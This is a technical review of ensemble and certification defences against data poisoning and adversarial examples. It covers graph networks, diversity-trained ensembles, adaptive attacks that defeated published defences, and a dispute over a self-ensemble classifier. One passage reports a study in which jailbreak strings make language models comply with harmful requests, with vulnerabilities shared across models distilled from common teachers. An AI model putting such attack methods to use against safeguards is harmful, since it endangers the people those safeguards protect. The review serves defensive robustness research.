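Partition voting does not require independent training examples. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, showed that it is enough for each item the attacker can poison to go to a partition that does not depend on any other such item. They treat the node features as trustworthy and use them to assign everything else:

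- For a label, the defender hashes the features of its node.
- For an edge, the defender joins the features of its two nodes, hashes them in both orders and adds the results, so the order of the nodes makes no difference.

As with images, flipping a label affects only one model. Inserting or deleting an edge also affects only one, but moving an edge can affect two. The usual certificate of half the vote gap then applies to label flips, edge changes or a mixture of both. It does not apply to feature changes, because every model uses all the features.

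Graphs pose a harder problem because they have too little data to split. Cora-ML, a standard citation graph, has 2,810 papers in seven classes and 7,981 edges. This experiment used 843 training labels. With 80 partitions, each model gets about ten labels, and the ensemble's accuracy is roughly 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single network. With 800 partitions, each model gets about ten edges and can learn almost nothing from the citations.

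An ensemble that learns nothing from the edges has no advantage over a plain network that ignores them. The plain network classifies 74.02% of Cora-ML's test nodes correctly, and no change to the edges can affect it. Gosch and colleagues therefore count a certificate against edge poisoning as useful only if its certified accuracy exceeds the plain network's accuracy.

Their solution lets each model add missing labels or edges to its own partition. When labels are scarce, the model first spreads known labels along the edges to neighbouring nodes and keeps the 50 most confident guesses per class. It then trains on these, adds its own most confident predictions and trains again. When edges are scarce, it predicts the class of every node and adds edges between nodes it confidently places in the same class. Because no information passes between partitions, each poisoned item still affects only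 one model and the certificate remains valid.

This usually restored accuracy to between 70% and 80% when there was no attack, and certified accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew. With 80 label partitions, the certificates can cover at most 40 flips, and with 800 edge partitions, at most 400 edge changes. Certifying against both kinds of poisoning at once worked on PubMed, a graph with 19,717 papers. The smaller graphs had only enough data for about ten partitions, and hardly any predictions on them had a certificate against even one change.

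The guesses depend on linked nodes usually sharing a class. In tests on artificial graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well above 70%. Training many graph networks takes much less computation than training many language models. On Cora-ML, each label partition took 6.4 seconds on an old graphics card, or less than nine minutes for all 80. Adding edges is slower and did not scale to a graph with more than a million edges.

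An earlier method, PGNNCert, is meant to cover features and whole nodes as well. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, proposes two ways to split a graph. The first assigns each edge separately, so a false node with 20 edges could affect 20 models. The second treats each edge as two one-way links and puts all the links leaving a node in the same partition. A false node then affects only one model however many edges it has, although changing a single edge may affect two. The certificates covered up to 25 changes with 50 models and up to 30 with 60.

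Gosch and colleagues reran the second version on four citation graphs and found that its certified accuracy against edge changes was always below the accuracy of a plain network that ignores edges. They also object that its guarantee for features does not hold for labelling individual nodes. Every model then trains on every node, so changing the features of one labelled node can affect all the models. The objection does not apply to labelling whole graphs, such as molecules, because the defender removes nodes that belong to other partitions.

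Gosch and colleagues tested their ensemble against only one attack. They designed false edges to harm a single graph network and added them to the ensemble's training data. With 800 partitions, the false edges barely reduced accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they did not design the attack around the partitions or the vote. An adaptive attack would have to choose edges by how they affect the training of hundreds of separate models, and Gosch and colleagues say no established method can do this.

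## Ensembles trained so that attacks do not transfer between members

Voting protects less against evasion than against poisoning, because every member receives the same altered test input. Several training methods are designed to make the members differ enough that one alteration does not fool most of them.

### Why voting alone does little

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members to independent training, which does not stop the members from learning similar features.

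Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) found in *LOTOS* that combining ordinary networks helps little against transferred attacks. They made adversarial examples on separately trained CIFAR-10 networks and tested ensembles of different sizes against them. A single ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 16.1%, an ensemble of three had 16.4%, and one of nine had 17.0%.

That attacker knew nothing about the members' parameters. A white-box attacker can target the combined output directly, and a linear example shows how much harder this is than fooling one member. Suppose $K$ linear classifiers each choose between two classes. Member $i$ computes the score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and is right when the score is positive. Each weight vector $w_i$ has length 1, and all members give the image the same score, $m$. Moving the image a distance $d$ directly against $w_i$ lowers that member's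 score by $d$, so fooling one member takes an L2 change of $m$.

The ensemble averages the scores. Its score on the image is also $m$, but its weight vector is the average of the members' vectors. If these are all at right angles to each other, the average has length

$$\left\| \frac{1}{K}\sum_i w_i \right\| = \frac{\sqrt{K}}{K} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

A change of size $d$ now lowers the score by at most $d/\sqrt{K}$, so the attacker needs a change of size $\sqrt{K}\,m$. With nine such members, the attacker needs a change three times as large as with one. If all the members have identical weights, the average still has length 1, and the ensemble is no harder to attack than a single member.

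Real members fall between these extremes. If every pair of weight vectors has the same cosine similarity $\rho$ (1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles), the ensemble multiplies the required change by

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

| Members | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 1 |

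With a similarity of 0.5, adding members cannot raise the factor above 1.42. Majority voting does worse than averaging when the members are unrelated, because the attacker needs to flip just over half of them. For nine members at right angles, flipping five takes a change of $\sqrt{5}\,m$, or about $2.24m$, compared with $3m$ for averaging.

The gain can also disappear when the attacker's change is limited by L-infinity distance, as in most of the tests below. Suppose each member uses a separate set of pixels. Their weight vectors are then at right angles, but an attacker who may change every pixel slightly can lower all the scores at once. If the members are equally sensitive to such changes, the ensemble fails at the same change per pixel as a single member.

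### Combinations of weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to three combinations and defeated all three.

The first was feature squeezing, which runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy. If the outputs differ too much, the system rejects the image. The two copies are meant to complement each other, since reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The inventors reported a detection accuracy of 99.74% against attackers who did not know about the defence. He and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded on every image, with these average L2 changes:

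| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combined detector took 23% more change than fooling colour reduction alone. He and colleagues call this change "still very small", which understates it for MNIST, because Papernot and McDaniel found that changes larger than 5 began to alter the digit. On CIFAR-10, fooling the combined detector took less change than fooling one of its parts. That can hardly reflect the true difficulty, since an image that passes the detector must get nearly the same wrong answer in all three versions. The attack on colour reduction alone probably did not find the smallest changes that work, in which case 0.945 overstates that defence's strength.

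The second combination used 21 digit classifiers. One covered all ten digits, and the other 20 each specialised in a subset, chosen according to which digits attacks most often confuse. The attack changed each image so that every classifier able to recognise a randomly chosen wrong digit would output that digit. The average change needed was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. By the linear formula, three or four unrelated members would give the same increase.

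For the third ensemble, He and colleagues combined three independently designed detectors of adversarial examples and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling the CIFAR-10 classifier without the detectors took an average change of 0.11, and evading all three as well took 0.18. Transfer between the detectors partly explains why the attack did not need a larger change. Examples made to evade one of the first two detectors evaded the other about half the time and the third more than 90% of the time. Examples made for the third detector evaded the first two only about a fifth of the time, but the joint attack succeeded despite this uneven transfer.

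### What the training methods penalise

If ensemble members trained independently turn out alike, one remedy is to penalise similarity during training. Four well-known methods do this, and they differ in the kind of similarity they penalise.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), the method of Pang and colleagues, trains members to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes while leaving the probability of the correct class alone. Earlier work trained members to make different errors, but modern networks make few errors on their training data, and forcing them to make more would reduce accuracy. For each training image, ADP removes the correct class from each member's output and scales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. The diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span, which for two members is $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

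Because probabilities cannot be negative, diversity is greatest only if no two members give any leftover probability to the same wrong class. For an image of a cat, one member might rank "dog" as the next most likely class, another "deer" and a third "frog". An attacker who pushes the image towards "dog" should then fool only the first member. The training objective also rewards uncertainty in the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect without this reward, because training can drive all the leftover probabilities to zero. They reported much better robustness with no real loss of ordinary accuracy.

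ADP's definition has a weakness, because it controls what the members output on training images, while an attacker exploits how those outputs change when the image changes. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a re-examination of recent defences, also points out that the original tests of ADP did not include the adaptive kind of black-box attack that it uses. Such attacks should fail if ADP prevents transfer.

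Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised similar gradients instead. If the gradients of two members' losses point the same way, one change to the image hurts both. Their Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients:

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x \text{loss}_a, \nabla_x \text{loss}_b)\big)$$

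They claimed protection only against black-box attacks. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data, trains a separate ensemble of five models, and transfers adversarial examples from it. The table shows the lowest accuracy under five such attacks for a small CIFAR-10 network, with L-infinity budgets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training of the target ensemble | No attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
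|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| GAL | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and others proposed in 2018, trains a single model. It uses adversarial examples made for other, fixed models, which prepares the model for transferred attacks. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared it with GAL and found that it helped far more, although adding GAL gave a further improvement.

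GAL's training goal could also produce gradient masking under white-box attack. The lowest cosine similarity that $K$ gradients can all have with each other is $-1/(K-1)$, or $-0.25$ for five members. If the gradients reach this minimum and are equally long, they cancel out exactly. An attacker who follows the gradient of the average loss then has no direction to move in, though each member may still be easy to fool.

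*DVERGE* (2020) targets the features that ensemble members learn. Networks often rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can alter. Training takes an image, say of a dog, and changes it slightly until an inner layer of one member responds as it would to another image, say of a ship. The other members then learn to classify the altered image as a dog. *DVERGE* repeats this for every pair of members, so each learns to ignore the patterns that mislead the others. According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), the original loss also included an ordinary classification term, which the practical version drops. *DVERGE* is close to adversarial training, except that each member trains on images altered to mislead the other members rather than itself.

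Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS) ensembles, published in 2021, are trained with a penalty on similar gradients, as in GAL, and another on gradients that change quickly from one point to the next. The second penalty matters because a gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. If the gradients change quickly, two members whose gradients differ at the original image may have similar ones a short distance away, which a multi-step attack can exploit. According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, TRS outperformed the earlier methods when it appeared. The TRS research also found that adversarial examples transfer more readily between two models as both become more accurate, which limits what all such training can achieve.

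### Three ensembles under adaptive attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences, including three ensembles published with claims of white-box robustness. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget in brackets.

| Defence | Original evaluation | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% (0.01) | 0% (0.01) |
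| Error-correcting output codes | 57% (0.031) | under 5% (0.031) |
| EMPIR | 13.5% (0.1) | 1.5% (0.031) |

Existing attacks defeated ADP. Its original evaluation used many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so they could reach the edge of the budget only if they never changed direction. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the images that were still classified correctly lowered accuracy to 0%.

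The original results gave reason for doubt, because at a budget of 0.02 ADP appeared to beat an adversarially trained network, by 30.4% to 27.8%, though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. The defence failed completely at the table's budget of 0.01, which is an easier test than most because it is only about a third of the usual 8/255.

In an ensemble based on error-correcting output codes, each member learns a different way to split the classes into two groups. For example, one member might separate cats, ships, frogs and trucks from all other classes. Each class has a codeword, which lists the correct output of every member for that class, and the ensemble predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the members' actual outputs. Researchers hoped that adversarial examples would not transfer between members because the members perform different tasks.

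The code computed the loss by squeezing each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, taking a logarithm, applying a softmax, and taking another logarithm. These steps made the gradients numerically unreliable, much as the saturated softmax did in defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and attacked the raw scores, which lowered accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, lowered accuracy to below 5%.

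The original paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and cited the decline in accuracy up to that point as evidence against gradient masking. But an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten equally common classes. The 40% accuracy therefore showed that the attack was failing.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their numbers with very few bits. The original evaluation accounted for the fact that rounding can hide gradients, but it included no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and attacked the result with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, where the original attack had used 40. They knew this target was not ideal, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the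 three members, but the attack still succeeded. The table understates the drop in EMPIR's accuracy because its two figures use different budgets, 0.1 in the original evaluation and 0.031 in the later one. Every change within 0.031 is also within 0.1, so the accuracy at the original budget can be no higher than 1.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues claim only that none of these evaluations had shown that diversity among members works, not that it is worthless. GAL, DVERGE and TRS were not among the thirteen defences they examined.

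### Diversity combined with adversarial training

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, tested all four diversity methods with AutoAttack, but only after adding adversarial training to each. They reuse the name ensemble adversarial training for this combination, but here the result is an actual ensemble, whose members train on attacks against themselves or against the group.

They also proposed a method of their own, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT). Suppose an ensemble has three members, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $b$ and $c$ disagree about an altered image, $a$ has the deciding vote, so $a$ should take special care with it. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities that $b$ and $c$ give to the correct class. While $a$ trains, CEAT penalises any difference between its outputs on the altered and the original image, and multiplies this penalty by

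$$e^{\mu |h_b - h_c|}$$

With $\mu = 5$, an image to which $b$ gives 0.9 and $c$ gives 0.2 counts about 33 times as much as one on which they agree. A similar penalty on unaltered images protects ordinary accuracy, and the defender can favour either penalty. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| Method, with adversarial training | No attack | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
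| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| CEAT, favouring accuracy | 89.14% | 52.07% | 46.74% |
| CEAT, favouring robustness | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

None of the four older methods reaches the 48.04% that a single adversarially trained ResNet18 achieved under AutoAttack in the robust distillation experiments. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differed, but it gives no sign that the diversity penalties add much to adversarial training. Li and colleagues don't list an ensemble with adversarial training alone beside the others, which would isolate the effect of diversity. Adding the CEAT penalties to the older methods raised ADP to 42.97% under AutoAttack, GAL to 44.15% and TRS to 45.74%.

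The gap between the last two columns is also a reason for caution. AutoAttack reduced ADP's accuracy to almost 10 points below the PGD figure, and that of the more robust version of CEAT to 7.5 points below. When one attack beats another by this much, a third may do better still, and given Yu, Gao and Xu's findings about such ensembles, even the AutoAttack figures may be too high.

### Smooth members resemble each other

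A second way to strengthen an ensemble is to make each member more robust, for example by limiting its Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. A low constant makes the network smooth, so small changes to an image have less effect on its output.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that limiting every layer in this way conflicts with diversity. As they tightened the limit, individual networks became more robust, but the adversarial examples that still fooled one network were more likely to fool another. They suggest that the limit leaves networks fewer ways to fit the data, so the networks end up more similar. They also proved a bound for two models whose losses have a Lipschitz constant of $L$. If adversarial examples are made for one model by changing images by at most $\varepsilon$, the two models' average losses on these examples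 differ by at most $2L\varepsilon$ more than they do on the unaltered images. A smaller $L$ therefore forces the models to respond more alike. This doesn't prove that attacks transfer, because the models could also respond alike by both resisting the attack. The researchers present the link between the limit and transfer as a conjecture, based mainly on their experiments.

LOTOS keeps the members smooth but makes them sensitive in different directions. Each layer of a network amplifies some input direction more than any other. LOTOS penalises a layer for responding to the direction that the corresponding layer of another member amplifies most. Penalising only the first layer worked nearly as well as penalising every layer, so the members can have different architectures. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against transferred attacks.

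| Training | 1 member | 3 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Smooth | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Smooth, with LOTOS | n/a | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Only the LOTOS ensemble gains much from extra members, as expected from the linear example when members' sensitive directions barely overlap. The gain was much smaller in the main experiment, which used three ResNet-18 networks in a different set-up. Robust accuracy was 30.3% for the ordinary ensemble, 35.2% for the smooth one and 36.3% for the LOTOS one. Smoothness therefore accounts for 4.9 points of the reported 6-point improvement, and LOTOS for 1.1. When every member was also adversarially trained, these accuracies were 60.1%, 60.9% and 61.7%.

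The same experiments included an independent test of TRS. On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18 networks trained with TRS reached 30.8%, barely more than the ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, they reached 12.3%, compared with 15.2% for the ordinary ensemble. With another architecture, TRS improved on ordinary training by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not tune TRS's default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Adding LOTOS to TRS raised the ResNet-18 figures to 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and 20.7% on CIFAR-100, but accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell from 73.28% to 67.23%.

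### Black-box gains and white-box gains

The improvements from GAL and LOTOS, and the TRS results just described, all concern transferred attacks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used white-box attacks on one member at a time to see whether the result would fool another, but they did not attack the ensemble's combined output. Their results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who has the members' parameters and can follow their joint gradient. The white-box evidence is worse for ensembles. ADP, output codes and EMPIR lost nearly all their claimed robustness, and the better scores in Li and colleagues' tests came with adversarial training.

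Even a gain in black-box robustness depends on the surrogate, the model the attacker uses to prepare adversarial examples. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) transferred attacks from different surrogates to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Attacks from an ordinary surrogate fooled the classifiers 44.0% of the time on average, and those from an adversarially trained one 76.0%. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed: attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded 83.9% of the time, and those from two adversarially trained ones less than 30%. An evaluator who tries only one kind of surrogate can easily pick the one that produces weaker attacks.

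Jiang and Chen also found that a common default setting, which randomly resizes the image at every step of the attack, can make the attack weaker. On ImageNet, it raised the attack's success rate with the ordinary surrogate to 58.6% but lowered it with the adversarially trained surrogate to 65.7%. A defence tested with the adversarially trained surrogate and this setting would therefore look about 10 points more robust than it is. Jiang and Chen did not study surrogates made of several models, so the size of this error in tests like Kariyappa and Qureshi's is unknown.

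Transfer tests also leave out black-box attackers who query the ensemble. These attackers see how the whole ensemble responds to each change they make to an input, so they don't need adversarial examples that transfer between its members.

Some defenders try to keep the attacker in the black-box position by changing the models. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an object detector for self-driving cars that generates a new ensemble from random noise for every video frame. Wu and colleagues assume that an attacker may know everything except the noise. An attacker can still optimise a sticker against many random draws at once, just as attackers already do for changes in distance and lighting. The ensemble is also slow. On a small onboard computer, one detector processed 66.9 frames per second and ten processed 5.4. A second mode therefore starts the ensemble only when a tracked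 object suddenly disappears.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied a slower version of the same idea, in which the defender switches to another model only after detecting an attack. The defender can do this without retraining because many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. In their experiments, mostly with decision trees and linear models, a more diverse collection offered better replacements. It also revealed more about the training data to anyone who could inspect the models, since each one gives different information about the same examples.

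### Weaknesses shared across models

The tests so far measure whether one adversarial example fools one model or one ensemble. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) asked how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a collection of models. They divide this number by the number of models to get the collection's systemic adversarial robustness. If one altered input fools all ten models in a collection, the models share a weakness, whereas if it takes ten inputs, each model fails in its own way.

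Finding the smallest set of attacks is computationally hard, so a program estimates its size step by step. It searches for one input that fools as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. The estimate can be too high, because a better search might find inputs that fool more models at once.

The first experiment compared three collections of MNIST classifiers. The models in the first collection differed only in their random starting parameters, those in the second also differed in training data and method, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. At the smallest attack budget, 0.05, the third collection took substantially more distinct attacks to break than the other two. Training the same network several times from different starting parameters therefore gives a defender little of the diversity that voting depends on.

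Distillation from a common teacher reduced diversity further. The researchers had one network label 240,000 images of digits and trained 20 varied students on the labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the students fell substantially, but the success rate against individual students hardly changed, so testing each student separately would have missed the effect. Defenders who combine ensembles with distillation may therefore lose some of the benefit of having several members if they distil every member from the same teacher, even a robust one.

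Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. In their study, an attack is a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in a collection before and after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus.

| Collection | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
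|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models, mostly from one family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 8 models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Shared weaknesses may not explain the whole decline. A model that complies with a harmful request without any attack counts as compromised, so fine-tuning that weakened the models' refusals would also lower the number of attacks needed. In a separate test on ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15.0%, which suggests that weaker refusals were only part of the cause. Fine-tuning each model on a different teacher's outputs would be a cleaner test of whether the common teacher caused the decline.

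## The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" image classifier

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from the layers of a single image classifier rather than from separate networks. They reported robust accuracy close to or above the best published results, without adversarial training. Three months later, an independent evaluation attributed most of this apparent robustness to gradient masking. The evaluation had a bug, and its corrected figures show that the classifier has some robustness, but far less than originally reported.

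### Several resolutions and many layers

The human eye constantly makes tiny movements, so a person sees an object in many slightly different views, while an ordinary network gets one sharp image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, both then at Google DeepMind, suspected that the extra views help to make human vision robust. Their classifier therefore receives several versions of each image at once:

1. Copy the 32-by-32 image at four resolutions: 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across.
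2. Add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour at random.
3. Scale all the copies to full size and stack them, so that the network receives 12 channels instead of the usual three.

Most of the experiments in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" used a ResNet152 that was pretrained on ImageNet, given new first and last layers, and then trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The paper describes the method as needing no extra data, although ImageNet is extra data in the ordinary sense. A smaller network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still had a measured robust accuracy of 64.06%, so pretraining wasn't essential to the result.

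The second part of the design uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a linear classifier to each layer, so that every layer makes its own prediction. When they attacked the final output, most earlier layers still classified the image correctly. For example, when they altered an image of a dog so that the last layer classified it as a car, the middle layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly caused errors in the same part of the network. The layers can therefore act as members of an ensemble, which the paper calls a self-ensemble.

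Like many of the transfer tests on ordinary ensembles, these tests targeted one member at a time instead of the whole ensemble.

### CrossMax

Averaging the members' logits lets an attacker win by pushing one member's logit extremely high. CrossMax, the rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used instead, has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit.
2. From each class's results, subtract the highest result that any member gives that class.
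3. Take the median result for each class, and predict the class with the highest median.

The first subtraction stops a single member from dominating, and the second stops a class from winning through one extreme score. In a self-ensemble, the third step uses the third-highest result instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

In the following invented example, an attacker has made model 3 extremely confident that a cat is a ship.

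| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, logits | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Model 2, logits | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 3, logits | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Plain average | 3 | 2.3 | 7 |
| Model 1, after both subtractions | 0 | -1 | -5 |
| Model 2, after both subtractions | 0 | 0 | -3 |
| Model 3, after both subtractions | -20 | -18 | 0 |
| CrossMax result | 0 | -1 | -3 |

The plain average predicts "ship", while CrossMax predicts "cat". To change the CrossMax result, the attacker has to fool a second model.

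Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the rule on ten separately trained ResNet18 networks with an attack budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with the median alone, 22% with both subtractions, and 0% with the subtractions in the opposite order.

### The claimed results

The main evaluation used the version of AutoAttack meant for classifiers with random components, at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. The strongest model combined three self-ensembles from separate training runs. In the table, "with" means the researchers also trained the network briefly on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method.

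| Model | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.44% | 46.88% | 25.00% | 37.50% |
| Self-ensemble | 53.12% | 67.94% | 46.29% | 47.85% |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.88% | 78.13% | 48.16% | 51.28% |
| Best earlier result | n/a | 73.71% | n/a | 42.67% |

The 78.13% would still be above the current CIFAR-10 record. But the CIFAR-10 figures for the ResNet152 models come from only 128 test images, so chance alone could explain a four-point lead.

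The paper also lists lower accuracy figures, measured after each of AutoAttack's two attacks. For three self-ensembles on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, accuracy after the second attack was 37.32% instead of 48.16%, and the lower figure is below the earlier best. The difference probably comes from the random noise, since an altered image that fools the classifier once may fail when the noise changes. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs it to fool the classifier only once.

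As further evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed that attacks on their classifier can produce recognisable pictures, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce meaningless speckle. They started from a plain grey image and changed it step by step to raise the score of one class, which produced a picture of that class. They printed four such pictures for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 to show that they had not selected the best ones. When they started from photographs, the attack split a pear into two apples and turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. They proposed that a model will also be robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people.

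They also considered gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. In one test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 self-ensemble, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain average. Measured robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. However, the test left the noise and CrossMax's two subtractions in place, and either could still have hidden gradients from the attack.

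Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the work as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

### How the noise and CrossMax hid the gradients

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and traced the problem to its randomness and its combining rule.

The randomness makes each gradient unreliable. The classifier draws new noise, shifts and colours every time the attacker computes a gradient, so a direction that works for one draw may not work for the next. An attack that takes many small steps can therefore keep changing direction and make little progress.

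CrossMax removes much of the remaining information. In the cat example, models 1 and 2 both rank "cat" first, so the subtractions set its score to exactly 0 for both. The score stays at 0 when the logits change slightly, so its gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to make the image look less like a cat. The score for "ship" has a gradient, but only from model 2, the median member. Model 1 contributes nothing until another member's score becomes the median, and then the gradient's direction can change abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this constant switching as a cat-and-mouse game that makes the attacker's job harder, but it does so only for an attacker who follows the gradient of the exact rule.

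Attackers have standard remedies for both problems. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradients from many random draws, which largely cancels the effects of individual draws. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces the random part to about a tenth. For an awkward combining rule, the attacker computes gradients through a smoother substitute, such as a plain average of the members' logits, and then checks the altered image against the real classifier. Carlini and Wagner had worked around the saturated softmax of distilled networks in a similar way.

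### The bug and the corrected figures

Fort tried to reproduce the first version of the evaluation and found that its attack had exceeded the permitted budget. As he explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the code limited the change in each round to 8/255. But the code measured that change from the previous round's altered image instead of from the original. In Fort's test, the largest change to a pixel value was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three.

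The evaluators reported that the attack exceeded the limit by a factor of ten, while Fort reported a factor of up to 20, or 160/255. Both may be right, because 160/255 is the maximum after 20 full rounds, and Fort's printed example reached 83/255, about ten times the limit. At 160/255, an attacker could turn any image plain grey, so low accuracy at that budget would not be evidence against the defence. Comparing each finished image with its original would have revealed the error. The evaluators acknowledged it in December 2024, shortly after Fort found it, and released a corrected version in February 2025.

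The corrected attack keeps its perturbations within 8/255. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images per dataset on models built with the official code and without adversarial training.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy before the adaptive attack | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

With only 100 images, sampling error could easily shift the lower figures by three or four points. They are still above 0%, the usual accuracy of an ordinary network under a strong attack at this budget, so the classifier may have some real robustness, although both figures are only upper bounds. An adversarially trained ResNet18 is far more robust on CIFAR-10, with about 48% accuracy under AutoAttack.

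Fort objected that the evaluators had used a weak demonstration model from a public notebook. In his own preliminary test, a stronger self-ensemble built from all 54 layers of a ResNet152 had a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under an adaptive attack that respected the limit. This supports his point that the defence retains some robustness. But if the result is close to 20%, his own attack more than halved the robust accuracy originally reported for the self-ensemble. There appear to be no published independent tests of the 54-layer version or of the adversarially trained models behind the 78% and 51% claims.

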